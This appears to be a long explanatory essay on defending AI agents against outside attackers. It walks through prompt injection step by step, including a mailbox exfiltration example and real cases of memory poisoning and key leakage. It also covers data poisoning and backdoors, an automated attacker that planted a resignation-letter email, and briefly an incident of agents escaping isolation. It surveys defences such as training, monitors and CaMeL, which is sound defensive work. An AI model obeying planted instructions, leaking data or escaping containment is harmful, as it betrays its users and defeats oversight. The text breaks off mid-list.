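# Securing AI Systems Against Outside Hackers as an Engineering Problem

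## What it means to hack an AI system

A large language model, the kind of AI behind ChatGPT and its rivals, is a very large set of numbers that a computer uses to continue a piece of text. Companies turn these models into products by wrapping software around them, running that software in data centres, and connecting it to mailboxes, files and the web. Hacking an AI system means reading, changing, steering or disabling any part of that system without permission. Hackers can use old methods, such as stealing a password, but also methods that exist only because a model is involved. For example, an outsider can sometimes take control of an AI assistant just by writing something that the assistant later reads.

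Security engineers sort attacks by the property they break. Confidentiality fails when someone learns what they should not, integrity fails when someone alters data or behaviour, and availability fails when rightful users cannot get the service. *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), a taxonomy from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, classifies attacks on AI in much the same way. For models that generate text or images, it adds a class called misuse, in which someone gets round the developer's restrictions on what the model may produce.

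### The parts, and what an outsider can do to them

Developers make a model by adjusting its numbers until it predicts a huge body of text well. They collect much of this training data from the public web, where anyone can publish. An outsider can therefore attempt data poisoning, which means planting material to make the finished model behave as the attacker wants. Poisoning damages the model's integrity. Attacks can also breach secrecy, because outsiders can learn something about the training data from the model. In a membership inference attack, an outsider works out whether a particular record, say one patient's file, was in the training set. The simplest method that Vassilev and colleagues describe works because training lowers a model's error on the examples it has seen. The attacker guesses that the patient's file was in the training set if the model's error on it is below the average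 for training examples.

The numbers that make up a model are its **weights**, and anyone with a copy can run the model. An outsider may steal the file, or try to rebuild the model by sending it queries and studying the answers. Vassilev and colleagues report results showing that queries cannot recover a model exactly, and that even making a copy that behaves the same is computationally infeasible in general, though attackers have several techniques for partly succeeding. A loss of secrecy often leads to further attacks, since someone who holds the weights can search them for weaknesses at leisure. An attacker can also damage a model's integrity by altering its weights, or by publishing a doctored model for others to build on. Such a model may, for instance, contain a backdoor, a hidden behaviour that appears only when a chosen trigger is present.

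The **context** is all the text the model works from at one time: the developer's standing instructions (the system prompt), the user's request, documents, and the results of earlier steps. An outsider who gets text into the context can try to steer the model's output, which is an attack on integrity and can also compromise the other two properties. Some products save notes between conversations and load them into later contexts, so one successful attack can affect later conversations. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* (2026), a position paper from researchers at Google, NVIDIA and several universities, describes such a case in ChatGPT's Mac app. A hostile web page or document planted an instruction in the app's saved memories, and from then on the app sent the user's conversations to the attacker's server.

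**Tools** are functions that the model can call, such as searching a mailbox or running a command, and a model with tools is an agent. Tools determine how much harm an attacker can do by hijacking the model's context. In another case from the same paper, an instruction hidden in a code file led Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, to read secret keys and send them out through a network command. Anthropic had required human approval for many commands that could send data to unknown places, but had mistakenly exempted this one. An attacker can also supply the tool. Chu (2026), in *A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents*, describes tool servers whose descriptions (the text a model reads to learn what a tool is for) contain hidden instructions to leak data. Tools that can delete files or shut down a machine also put availability at risk.

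The **serving software** receives requests, assembles the context, runs the model and carries out its tool calls. It also has to keep each customer's data separate. Ordinary programming mistakes here can harm any of the three properties, as they can in other software. In August 2026 the programmer Simon Willison described a flaw, since fixed, that exposed reasoning text that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google had meant to keep hidden.

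The **hardware** is the lowest layer. Chips give off electromagnetic signals as they compute, and Vassilev and colleagues cite work that recovered simple neural networks from those signals. They also cite a team that extracted larger networks with Rowhammer, a technique that disturbs memory cells by repeatedly reading neighbouring ones. Outsiders need no such skill to reduce a system's availability, because they can send inputs that take an unusual amount of computation to process. Confidential computing is one defence against the threats to secrecy. The processor keeps data encrypted while in use and proves to a remote party which software it is running. This does little to protect the context, though. *When Agents Handle Secrets* (2026), a survey of confidential computing, points out that an agent's authority lies in the natural language of the system prompt, the user's instruction and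 the conversation so far, and that no chip can establish that those words still mean what the user intended.

A filter on incoming mail will not detect that someone has copied the model's weights. Chu claims to prove more generally that a control at one layer of an agent cannot detect an attack confined to another layer, though the proof comes from a single-author preprint and depends on how the layers are defined.

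### Who counts as an outside attacker

An outside attacker, or third party, is anyone who tries to do these things and is not the developer, the operator or the authorised user. OpenAI's *Understanding prompt injections* (2025) similarly defines a third party as someone who "is not the user and not the AI". Three other kinds of problem can resemble outside attacks.

A jailbreak is a user's own attempt to make a model break its developer's rules, for example by coaxing it into giving forbidden advice. Willison (2024) objects to calling this prompt injection, which Willison defines as an attack on an application that joins trusted text from its developer to untrusted text from elsewhere. Under that definition, jailbreaking is different because it works against the safety training of the model itself. It also gives users what they asked for, whereas a third party who hijacks someone's assistant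 can harm that person, usually without their knowledge.

Usage in the literature is looser than this. *A Framework for Formalizing LLM Agent Security* (Siu, He and colleagues, 2026) keeps the term "direct prompt injection" for an authorised user whose request conflicts with the system prompt, and calls the third-party kind "indirect". More usefully, it observes that wording alone doesn't show whether an instruction is an attack. A user doing a clean-up can legitimately tell an agent to delete a certain file, but the same sentence in a web page is an attack. Telling the two apart requires knowing where the sentence came from and what the user wanted done.

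Developers who change a model on purpose are not attackers in this sense either, even when the change removes safeguards, because they have the authority to make it. The same change is an attack if a stranger makes it using a stolen password. Suppliers are harder to classify, because whoever publishes a doctored model is its developer but also a third party to the company that builds a product on it.

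A model can also misbehave without an attacker steering it. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* cites an incident in which OpenAI's agents, running in internal evaluations with reduced safeguards, escaped isolation through shared infrastructure and compromised systems at both OpenAI and Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. This was an ordinary break-in for Hugging Face and a failure by OpenAI to contain its own system. Limiting what an agent may do can help in both situations, and the paper argues for limits that hold whatever the cause, but its case studies all concern outside adversaries.

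### How prompt injection works

OpenAI's page gives an example with an email assistant. Spelled out, the attack runs as follows.

1. The user asks the assistant to answer the mail that came in overnight, having already given it access to the mailbox.
2. The serving software puts together a context from the developer's instructions, the user's request and descriptions of the tools for searching, reading and sending mail.
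3. The model produces a call to the reading tool. The software runs the call and adds the new messages to the context.
4. One message comes from a stranger. Part of it reads like a request to the assistant, and the request concerns the user's bank statements.
5. The model continues the text. If the stranger's request carries enough weight in that prediction, the continuation is a call that searches the mailbox for statements, and after it a call that mails them to the stranger.

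The stranger used the assistant's own permissions to search and send, without guessing a password or exploiting a bug in the code. Each call, taken alone, looks like normal work for a mail assistant. The attack compromises integrity first, because the assistant is now following a stranger's instructions, and then secrecy. *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, a December 2025 post by David C for the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, describes this as a confused deputy problem, in which a component with privileges uses them on behalf of someone who has none. The post argues that classical confused deputies can be fixed, but that a language model is "inherently confusable".

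The reason lies in how the model processes text. Software splits the whole context into tokens, which are words or fragments of words, and converts each one to a number. The model receives these numbers as a single sequence and computes how likely each possible token is to come next. Developers insert tags to show where the user's words begin and where a tool's output begins, and a well-built system stops outsiders from inserting real tags of their own. But the tags are tokens too, and nothing built into the model forces it to treat the text after one tag as instructions and the text after another only as information. The tags have an effect only because training has made some continuations more likely than others.

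Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell (2026), in *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion*, measured how much the tags affect a model's internal representation of who wrote a text. They wrapped the same passages of web text in each of five tags and trained a simple classifier on the model's internal activations. Since only the tag differed, the classifier could learn only the tag's effect on those activations. They then took 200 real conversations and put the tag for tool output around text written in the style of a user. Across four models, the classifier rated this text 76 to 88% "user", whereas the rating should have been close to 0% if the tags determined the representation. The "user" rating also predicted whether attacks succeeded. In 1,000 attempts to make an agent leak a file, the attack succeeded 2% of the time when the planted command's rating was lowest and 70% when it was highest.

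The four models had between 20 and 120 billion weights, and larger models may distinguish the roles better. Even without a boundary between roles, some attacks usually fail. When Ye and colleagues hid plain injections in a web page, the attack succeeded 0 to 2% of the time against most of the models they tested and 26% of the time against one. A more elaborate attack built around the same command raised the success rate to between 56 and 70%. They think the models had memorised familiar attacks without learning to tell who was speaking.

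### Why the cure for SQL injection does not carry over

In September 2022, *Prompt injection attacks against GPT-3* (Willison, 2022) proposed the name "prompt injection", after SQL injection, a well-known website vulnerability. Riley Goodside had posted examples in which GPT-3, an early OpenAI model, was told to translate a sentence but followed instructions in the sentence instead.

SQL is the language programs use to query databases. A careless programmer builds a query by pasting whatever a visitor typed, such as a user name, into the middle of a command. A visitor can then type the punctuation that closes the name, followed by a command of their own, and the database will run it. Prepared statements, also called parameterised queries, prevent this. The program sends the command with a placeholder for the name, and the database works out the command's structure from that alone. The program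 sends the name separately, and the database uses it only to fill the placeholder, so whatever the visitor types, this query only searches for a user with that name.

Willison hoped for the same separation in language models, with one field for instructions and others for data. A reader told him that one OpenAI model already took its instruction and input separately and was still vulnerable. Four days after his first post, in *I don't know how to solve prompt injection*, he wrote that he knew how to beat SQL injection but had no idea how to reliably beat prompt injection. By April 2023 he had added a note to the first post calling a cure "extremely difficult, if not impossible" on current architectures. Separate fields in the interface achieve little if the model still receives one sequence. A language model has no equivalent of a database's parser, which assigns each piece of text its function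 before anything runs. David C concludes that prompt injection may never be fully mitigated as SQL injection was.

Unlike a database, which never needs to obey a user name, an agent often needs to act on what it reads. Better engineering of the input would not remove this further obstacle. In *Systems Security Foundations for Agentic Computing*, Christodorescu, Fernandes and colleagues (2025) point out that tool documentation is supposed to change an agent's behaviour. They also imagine an agent that has to summarise an entry in a bug tracker, finds that it depends on another entry, and sensibly summarises both. Even a perfect record of where every word came from would not determine which words the agent should act on.

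In Goodside's examples, the user was also the attacker. In *Not what you've signed up for*, Greshake, Endres and colleagues (2023) described the case that matters most for outside attackers, where hostile text is placed in a source that someone else's assistant will retrieve. They called this indirect prompt injection and demonstrated it on Bing's GPT-4 chat, where text invisible to the user on an open web page was enough to affect the model. They also described how an assistant that reads and sends email can receive a hostile message and pass it on, spreading it from mailbox to mailbox like a computer worm.

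### Threat models and assurance

Calling an AI system "secure" is meaningless without specifying the attacker and the security property. A threat model specifies both by describing what the attacker wants, knows, and can do, and which parts of the system the defender trusts.

In Siu and colleagues' threat model, the attacker wants to break secrecy or integrity, may know which tools the agent has and perhaps its system prompt, and can write user prompts, plant text in web pages and emails, and poison the agent's memory. The attacker cannot tamper with training or with the system's code. A defence that always stopped this attacker might still fail against poisoned training data or attacks on availability, which the threat model leaves out. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* assumes an attacker who controls web pages, documents, code repositories or tool outputs but has no access to the model's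 internals. It also treats the model as untrusted, since it may already contain a backdoor, and relies instead on a small set of other parts, such as the operating system and the component that checks actions. Engineers call these the trusted computing base, meaning the parts that must work correctly for the whole system to be secure.

Assurance is evidence that a stated property holds against a stated attacker. The strongest form is a theorem. For example, a training method is differentially private if adding or removing one person's record changes the probability of any outcome by at most a factor of e^ε, where the developer sets ε. When ε is small, no attacker can learn much from the result about whether a given record was in the data. Vassilev and colleagues note that this doesn't guarantee protection against model extraction, because the theorem covers the training data rather than the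 model. The guarantee also weakens as ε grows. They mention that the 2020 US Census release used ε = 19.61, which permits a factor of more than 300 million. Actual leakage may well be far smaller than that bound allows, but the evidence for this has to come from outside the theorem, usually from attacking the system and seeing what leaks.

Nearly all the assurance for language models is of this experimental kind. Christodorescu and colleagues say that training a model never to do something yields only a statistical guarantee, which depends on the inputs. In their example, a check correctly refuses 99% of unauthorised requests, and an attacker can exploit the remaining 1%. That rate might be acceptable against random faults, but an attacker can try again. If each attempt had an independent 1% chance of success, 69 attempts would give the attacker a better than even chance, and 300 would give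 about 95%. Real attempts are not independent, and because attackers learn from failure, these figures understate their chances. However, David C notes that a run of failed attempts also gives the defender something to detect. When Anthropic reported in 2025 that its new models, with safeguards on, had stopped 86 to 89% of injection attacks in one set of tests, Willison commented that "in application security, 99% is a failing grade".

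### Security policy and corporate policy

The word "policy" has two meanings in this field, and people arguing about AI security often switch between them. In engineering, a security policy is the exact set of rules for which actions and flows of data a system allows. Christodorescu and colleagues work out such a policy for an agent told to comment on issue 745 in GitLab, a site where programmers track their work, to say that the job is done. The agent may open issue 745 and write in the comment box, but it may touch nothing else in GitLab or in the user's browser session. A program can check every action the agent requests against these rules and refuse any they don't allow.

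A corporate policy is what a company says it will or will not do. OpenAI, for instance, says it pays outside researchers who demonstrate a realistic way to expose users' data. This may improve security considerably over time, but people have to carry it out, and no component of the assistant blocks an action because of it. OpenAI also lists an engineering measure, a sandbox that restricts what the model can change when it runs code.

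Someone has to write a security policy, and this is harder for an agent than for a phone app. An app does a fixed set of jobs, so its developer can list the permissions it needs in advance. A user gives an agent its job in a sentence and may change it in the next. If the user now asks for a summary of issue 745, the old rules no longer fit. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* acknowledges that enforcing a policy does not show that the policy captures what the user meant. The GitLab task is also easier to write a policy for than "Answer my overnight mail," which requires reading messages from strangers and writing back to them. Those permissions are most of what the thief of the bank statements needed. David C passes on a simple rule, from an online discussion between Willison and Baibhav Bista, that a model's privileges should drop to those of whichever party's text it is processing. Under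 this rule the assistant could not search the mailbox for bank statements while it handled the stranger's message, but it also could not look up last month's invoice for an honest customer who had written to ask about it.

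## The case for training models to resist manipulation

Mail software can check whether an assistant has permission to send a message, but not whether the user wanted that message sent, which depends on what the user asked for and what a stranger's email was meant to achieve. The model is the only component that processes both the request and the email as language. People who favour training therefore think the model is best placed to tell a legitimate request from a planted one. They also expect training to improve the model without taking away its tools or permissions.

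OpenAI describes prompt injection as social engineering aimed at AI, much like the phishing emails that trick people. An experienced bookkeeper who gets a stranger's request for bank statements can see that something is wrong without a list of forbidden recipients. In *Continuously hardening ChatGPT Atlas against prompt injection attacks* (2025), a post about its web browser, OpenAI says it wants people to trust an agent as they would "a highly competent, security-aware colleague or friend".

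Fixed limits make an agent less useful even when nobody is attacking. For example, an agent that reads mail only from approved senders can't answer a new customer. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body of AI developers, recommends such limits for riskier uses in *Emerging Security Practices for AI Agents*, but doubts that they can balance security and usefulness on their own. Supporters of training don't usually propose it alone either. OpenAI combines training with monitors, sandboxes and requests for user confirmation.

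### Ranking instructions by their source

In *The Instruction Hierarchy* (2024), Wallace, Xiao and colleagues at OpenAI compared existing language models to an operating system that runs every program with full privileges. Their remedy ranks the developer's system message above the user's messages, and both above the output of tools. The model should follow a lower-ranked instruction if it is "aligned", meaning that it fits the goals of the higher-ranked ones. For example, a car-sales chatbot should obey a user who asks it to speak Spanish, but not one who tells it to sell a car for $1. Web pages can also contain aligned instructions. If the user wants a basketball score, the model should act on a link that says to click for the score.

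The team generated training examples for both aligned and misaligned instructions. For aligned instructions, they split a request such as "write a 20 line poem in spanish" into pieces, placed the pieces at different ranks, and trained the model to answer as if it had received the whole request at once. For misaligned instructions, they trained the model to give the answer it would have given if it had never seen the instruction. To produce realistic web attacks, they trained a second model by reinforcement learning, a method that adjusts a model to earn more reward. This attacker planted instructions in search results and was rewarded when they confused the original model. The defended model then learned to answer as if the planted text were absent.

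In tests on GPT-3.5 Turbo, defence against attempts to extract the system prompt improved by 63%. Resistance to jailbreaks rose by more than 30%, although the training data contained no jailbreaks. The main drawback was over-refusal, meaning that the model sometimes ignored or refused harmless requests. Wallace and colleagues were confident that more data would fix this.

They also simplified the training data in a way that matters for defending against outside attackers, by treating every instruction found while browsing or using a tool as misaligned. This makes examples easy to generate, but the model loses some of the judgement that makes training attractive. By their own definition, the model should follow the link to the basketball score. An agent that has learned to ignore all such instructions will also struggle with tool documentation.

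Later researchers have made the ranking more detailed. *Training LLMs to Enforce Multi-Level Instruction Hierarchies via Gravity-Weighted Direct Preference Optimization* (2026) uses five levels and treats a violation near the top as worse than one near the bottom. The software still has to label each text correctly, however many levels there are. *When Context Gets Root* (2026) points to an attack called ChatInject, which forges role markers to make tool output look more privileged. Training can make a labelling mistake more harmful, because a model trained to prioritize system text will also prioritize an attacker's text that is mislabelled as system text.

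### Separating instructions from data

*StruQ* (Chen, Piet and colleagues, 2024) tried to give language models something like the prepared statements that stop SQL injection. An application hands over its instruction and its data separately. Ordinary code joins them with reserved marker tokens and deletes any imitation of those markers from the data. To teach the model what the markers mean, the team fine-tuned it on normal examples and on examples with an extra instruction in the data, where the correct answer ignored the extra instruction. The only training signal was the probability the model assigned to the correct answer.

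This cut the success rate of every hand-written attack tested to below 2%, with little or no loss of usefulness. It did much less against Greedy Coordinate Gradient (GCG), a program that uses a model's weights to search for a string of tokens that makes an attack work. On one model, GCG's success rate fell from 97% to 58%.

Chen, Chaudhuri and colleagues (2024), in *SecAlign*, blamed the training signal. A model with a vocabulary of V tokens can give V^L different answers of length L. Making one good answer more likely therefore has little effect on the probability of a particular bad one. Their method trains on both, using three pieces of text per example:

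- the attacked input *x*, such as a request for a Python function that tests whether a number is prime, with "Do dinosaurs exist?" planted in the data;
- the desirable answer *y_w*, which is the function;
- the undesirable answer *y_l*, which is a reply about dinosaurs.

Training then minimises

L = −log s( β log[π(y_w|x) / π₀(y_w|x)] − β log[π(y_l|x) / π₀(y_l|x)] ).

Here π(y|x) is the probability that the model in training gives answer *y* to input *x*, and π₀ is that probability for a copy frozen before training. The function *s* maps any number to a value between 0 and 1, and β, which the team set to 0.1, controls how much the comparison counts. The loss falls when the good answer gains probability relative to the bad one. Comparing against the frozen copy helps keep the model close to its original behaviour.

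SecAlign needs no human labelling. The planted instruction comes from another example in a public dataset, and that example's recorded answer serves as the undesirable response. Training used four data-centre GPUs and adjusted less than 0.5% of the weights. On two models, the strongest attacks succeeded 1% and 8% of the time, compared with 27% and 45% for StruQ. Most of these tests used the same planted command, to print the word "Hacked", but *A Critical Evaluation of Defenses against Prompt Injection Attacks* (2025) reports a 72% success rate for GCG against SecAlign on a more varied benchmark.

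SecAlign also made agents much worse at their tasks. Chen, Zharmagambetov and colleagues (2025), in *Meta-SecAlign*, applied it to a model with 70 billion weights and tested the model on AgentDojo, a set of tasks in which an agent calls tools. Without any attack, the share of tasks completed fell from 59.8% to 6.2%. The original training recipe always put the planted instruction at the end of the data, so the model learned to ignore whatever instruction came last. In an agent's context, that is often the user's request. When asked to read a landlord's notices and adjust a rent payment, a model trained this way returned an empty answer.

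The team instead put about half of the planted instructions at the beginning and used the model's own earlier answers as training targets. The retrained model completed 84.5% of the AgentDojo tasks, and attacks succeeded 1.9% of the time, down from 14.7% for the undefended model. The gain in usefulness was specific to this model, and the team could not fully explain it. Across eight measures of usefulness, the largest drop was 2.7 percentage points.

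This is good evidence that training need not make a model less capable, though the first version shows that it can. One result suggests that the model got better at treating text as data. When asked to rewrite commands without carrying them out, it succeeded 78.9% of the time, compared with 19.8% before training. The defence adds no computation when the model runs. But the GCG attack still succeeded 47.1% of the time, down from 98.1%, and Chen and colleagues state that prompt injection "is not solved". They also assume that the agent already knows which inputs it can trust.

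### Training against an automated attacker

A model trained only on simple planted commands may fail against more unusual ones. In December 2025, OpenAI described how it addressed this problem in Atlas by training a model to find attacks, then training the browser agent on the attacks that succeeded.

1. The attacking model proposes some text to plant in, say, an email.
2. A simulator runs the browser agent on a task in which it meets that text.
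3. The attacker receives a full record of the agent's reasoning and actions, revises the text, and tries again several times before submitting a final version.
4. Reinforcement learning adjusts the attacker according to whether its attacks achieve their goal.
5. OpenAI trains a new version of the agent against the strongest attacks, giving priority to those that currently beat it.

The attacker is rewarded for the outcome of a whole task, so it can learn attacks that unfold over tens or even hundreds of steps. In one attack it found, an email in the user's inbox told the agent to send a resignation letter to the user's chief executive. When the user later asked for an out-of-office reply, the agent sent the resignation letter instead.

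OpenAI's attacker has an advantage over outsiders, who can't see the agent's hidden reasoning. The company hopes the method will improve as its models do, since a more capable model makes a better attacker. The method takes a great deal of computation, and OpenAI must keep running it as real attackers change their methods. OpenAI sent a retrained agent to all Atlas users but published no success rates from before or after the training, so the improvement is hard to judge. It also wrote that prompt injection is "unlikely to ever be fully 'solved'".

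### Classifiers and monitors

Developers also train separate classifiers to monitor the main model and flag suspicious material in its inputs, outputs, or internal activations. These classifiers learn from examples labeled as attacks or as harmless text. OpenAI values its monitors because it can update them quickly when someone finds a new attack, without waiting to retrain the main model.

Anthropic published figures that separate the two effects in a browser extension. Its internal attacker combined techniques known to work and had 100 attempts in each environment. With no added safeguards, 8.0% of attacks succeeded against Claude Opus 4.5. The company's original safeguards reduced this only to 7.6%, but an improved set reduced it to 1.4%. For Claude Sonnet 4.5, the figures were 13.8%, 10.8% and 1.9%. These are shares of all attacks, not the chance that at least one of the 100 attempts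 succeeds. Anthropic warned that even a 1% rate "represents meaningful risk".

Classifiers take time and computation on every message, and they raise false alarms. If the system stops whenever it detects an attack, a stranger can disrupt it by sending something that looks like one. Chen, Chaudhuri and colleagues left such detectors out of their comparisons for SecAlign because they wanted a model that keeps serving the user during an attack. A classifier is also a trained model, so someone who poisons its training data may be able to make it miss certain attacks.

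The layers can still work well together. ClawSouls' *The most exciting line was buried in a system card* quotes Boris Cherny of Anthropic on Claude Opus 5, released in July 2026. Cherny says that training, classifiers that read the model's activations, and Claude Code's Auto Mode together reduce the success rate of injections to "~0".

### The success rates developers publish

The most informative recent comparison is in Anthropic's system card for Opus 5, which reports the tests the company ran before release. It uses an indirect prompt injection benchmark with 1,130 attacks and 28 scenarios covering coding, tool use and graphical interfaces. According to TechFeed, Anthropic developed the benchmark with the security firm Gray Swan, the UK AI Security Institute and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation. Schneier on Security's *Anthropic’s Opus 5 Is Better at Resisting Prompt Injection*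 (2026) reproduces the results.

| Model | Developer | Attacker succeeds within 15 attempts |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | Anthropic | 2.0% |
| Claude Mythos 5 | Anthropic | 2.6% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | Anthropic | 5.5% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | Anthropic | 5.9% |
| Muse Spark | Meta | 16.5% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | OpenAI | 20.0% |
| GPT-5.5 | OpenAI | 20.8% |

With a single attempt, the rate was 0.2% for Opus 5 and 0.5% for Opus 4.8. These figures support the case for training, since general ability doesn't seem to account for the tenfold difference between Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol. The comparison calls for some caution because Anthropic published it and its own model did best, although government institutes helped build the test. Gray Swan also has broader partnerships. Dziemian, Lin and colleagues (2026), a paper on Gray Swan's public competition for injection attacks, has co-authors from OpenAI,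 Meta, Anthropic and both institutes.

An attacker who can send email for free can easily make more than 15 attempts. VentureBeat reported figures for an earlier model, Claude Opus 4.6, showing that the number of attempts and the setting can matter a lot. In a restricted coding environment, all 200 attempts failed even without safeguards. When the model operated a graphical interface, a single attempt succeeded 17.8% of the time. By the 200th attempt, the rate was 78.6% without safeguards and 57.1% with them. Opus 5 may well do far better, but its result at 15 attempts can't establish how it would do at 200.

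Progress is hard to track over longer periods because the benchmarks change. The Decoder reports in *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* that, on an older Gray Swan benchmark, attacks on Opus 4.5 succeeded 4.7% of the time with one attempt, 33.6% with ten and 63% with 100. Anthropic has since retired its previous benchmark because its models had nearly reached the best possible score. Comparing the 63% with the 2.0% for Opus 5 would exaggerate the improvement, since both the attacks and the number of attempts differ.

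Anthropic also reported that no attacks succeeded against Opus 5 as a browser agent in 129 scenarios, a result The Decoder covered under the headline *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection*. If the scenarios were a random sample of everything the agent will meet, zero failures in 129 would be compatible, at the 95% confidence level, with a true failure rate of up to about 2.3%. Attackers don't choose their attacks at random, so even that bound may be too low.

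Claude Opus 5.5 followed in September. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for the model reports that it did about as well as Opus 5, or better, on every injection test, without the extra safeguards Anthropic uses in its products. In the same round of tests, it refused malicious requests less often than any other model evaluated, so resistance to injection doesn't imply caution in general. Cheaper models are improving too, as Pogorelec (2026) reported of Claude Haiku 5.5 in October in *Anthropic's new budget model gets much better at ignoring hidden commands*. These figures go out of date quickly, and Anthropic's *Announcements* already lists two newer models, Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2, released in November 2026.

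Other developers disclose less. TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* (2026) reports that the model rarely failed against attacks typed directly into a chat but failed more often against attacks arriving through tools and outside content, the route a third party would use. VentureBeat's comparison of developers' safety documents found that OpenAI gave a single score on known attacks for the previous model, GPT-5.5, and found no published injection test for Google's Gemini 3 models.

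Outside tests fill part of that gap, but their results differ sharply. In the Meta-SecAlign experiments, Chen and colleagues found that attacks on Gemini 3 Pro succeeded 2.3% of the time on AgentDojo and 74.6% on SEP, which tests whether a model answers an extra request placed in its data. For GPT-5, the rates were 0.2% and 52.6%. Publishing only the AgentDojo result would make either model look far more resistant to attack than publishing only the SEP result.

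### Certified robustness

Certified robustness is a proof that no attack of a specified kind can succeed, including attacks nobody has tried. The best-known method for large networks is randomised smoothing, which Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter put into its standard form for image classifiers in 2019.

The method makes many copies of an image and adds random noise to every pixel of each copy. The noise follows a bell curve with standard deviation σ. The classifier labels all the copies, and the most common label becomes the answer. Let pA be the probability that a noisy copy gets the most common label, and pB the probability that it gets the runner-up. The answer then stays the same for every change to the original image smaller than

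R = (σ/2)(Φ⁻¹(pA) − Φ⁻¹(pB)).

Φ⁻¹ turns a probability into a number of standard deviations on the bell curve. For example, Φ⁻¹(0.9) is about 1.28 and Φ⁻¹(0.1) is about −1.28. If σ = 0.5, pA = 0.9 and pB = 0.1, then R = 0.25 × 2.56, or about 0.64. The size of a change is the square root of the sum of the squared changes to each pixel value.

The proof works because a small change to the image shifts the cloud of noisy copies only slightly. The old and new clouds overlap so much that each label's share of the vote can change only by a limited amount. R is the distance at which the worst possible shift could make the two labels tie.

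A radius of 0.64 is too small to cover even a single black pixel turned white in a greyscale picture, if brightness runs from 0 to 1. More noise can widen the radius, but it also makes the images harder to classify. Each certificate needs thousands of runs of the classifier. Those runs only estimate pA and pB, so the certificate holds with high confidence rather than certainty.

This is difficult to apply to language because a word can't be changed by a tiny amount, as a pixel's brightness can. A researcher could count changed words instead, but deleting "not" from "do not pay" changes one word and reverses the meaning, while a complete paraphrase may preserve it. An image classifier chooses from a fixed list of labels, so researchers can take the most common label across noisy copies of an image. An agent's outputs are harder to combine because it writes long answers and calls tools, and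 two good answers may have few words in common.

Most importantly, a prompt injection can be a large change to the input. In the SecAlign threat model, the attacker can add an instruction of any length, so a guarantee that covers ten altered words doesn't protect against an attacker who writes a whole email.

Narrower proofs exist for text. Kumar, Agarwal and colleagues (2023) proposed erase-and-check, a method that protects a filter for harmful requests. It deletes tokens from the end of a request one at a time, runs the filter on each shortened version, and rejects the request if the filter flags any of them. If the filter would flag the original request, an attacker can't hide it by appending tokens, up to the number that the method deletes. The guarantee doesn't cover whether an agent should obey an email.

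Developers in 2026 still support their claims about prompt injection with measured success rates like those in the table. OpenAI acknowledges that the nature of the attack makes deterministic guarantees difficult. The Frontier Model Forum credits one design, CaMeL, with such guarantees, but they come from a program outside the model that tracks the source of each piece of data and restricts what the agent may do with it.

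## The case for distrusting the model and enforcing limits outside it

An operating system runs programs without checking whether they can be trusted. It gives each program its own memory, requires it to request access to files and network connections, and refuses any request the rules don't allow. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* argues that agents need the same treatment. It treats the model as an untrusted component and says security has to come from software that checks the model's requests when it tries to act, such as by opening a file, running a command or sending a message.

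The paper calls for a security argument that would still hold if the model were replaced with another, so accepting its position doesn't require a low opinion of any particular model. It supports training as a way to reduce the burden on the other defences, but argues that security shouldn't depend on training, partly because attackers have repeatedly beaten trained defences, first in image classifiers and then in language models.

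*Toward Securing AI Agents Like Operating Systems* (Pirch, Horlboge and colleagues, 2026) compares AI agents to operating systems part by part. The model corresponds to an untrusted user, and the software that runs it corresponds to the kernel, the core of an operating system that controls access to everything else. Tools are like system calls, the requests programs make to the kernel, and the context is like memory. The paper also examines four popular open-source agents that can work with a user's files and accounts. All four mix trusted and untrusted text in one context, which is somewhat like letting every program on a computer write into the others' memory.

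### Four principles from operating systems

Least privilege means giving each component only the permissions its task needs. The ChatGPT app that sent users' conversations to an attacker could contact any server, even when nothing the user had asked for required it. If the app had been able to reach only the servers a task needed, it could not have sent the conversations to the attacker.

Complete mediation means checking every request, with no way around the check. Engineers call the component that does this a reference monitor. It has to check requests at a level where their effects are clear, which is hard when an agent operates a web browser. The agent produces clicks and keystrokes, and a rule about clicks is useless when one click opens a photo and another confirms a payment. Christodorescu and colleagues describe a system called ceLLMate that instead checks the messages the browser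 sends to the website in HTTP, the protocol of the web. The browser has to send these messages whatever the agent clicks, and they show what the click would do.

Tamper resistance means that attackers can't change the monitor, its rules or anything else it relies on. The ChatGPT app also failed this requirement, because it treated saved memories as the user's own preferences but let text from a web page change them. Pirch and colleagues found a more basic weakness in the four agents they studied. Each controls file access with the same privileges it uses to process incoming text, so an attacker who takes over the text processing can reach the file rules without crossing another barrier.

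These principles can't by themselves stop the theft of bank statements in the earlier example, because a mail assistant may have good reasons both to read statements and to write to strangers. Information flow control adds rules about where data may go after the agent has read it. Software labels each piece of data, copies the labels to whatever the agent makes from it, and blocks flows that the labels forbid. Garby, Gordon and Sands (2026), in *The LLMbda Calculus*, use the labels U for untrusted and S for secret. If a program computes *c* from *a* and *b*, then

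label(c) = label(a) ∪ label(b).

A reply that draws on a stranger's email and a bank statement carries the labels of both, {U, S}. A tool that mails outsiders can reject anything marked S, and a payment tool can reject anything marked U. All eleven real attacks in *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* violated the principle of secure information flow.

### How CaMeL works

In *Defeating Prompt Injections by Design*, Debenedetti and colleagues (2025) present CaMeL, an agent that enforces limits outside the model. It builds on Willison's 2023 "dual LLM" pattern, in which a planning model sees the user's request and decides which tools to use but never reads untrusted text, while a reading model handles that text and has no tools. As Nikolaou, Eckhoff and colleagues (2026) explain in *CaMeLoT*, CaMeL adds an interpreter that runs the program the planning model writes and records where each value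 came from and who may read it. Debenedetti and colleagues call these records capabilities.

Suppose a user asks the agent to send Bob the document he requested at their last meeting, and says that Bob's address is in the meeting notes.

1. The planning model, working from this request alone, writes a short program in a restricted form of Python. The program opens the notes, gets an address and a document name from them, opens the document and sends it to the address.
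2. The interpreter opens the notes and labels them with their source.
3. The reading model receives the notes and returns an address and a document name in a fixed format. The interpreter stores both and labels them as coming from the notes.
4. The interpreter opens the document and records who may read it.
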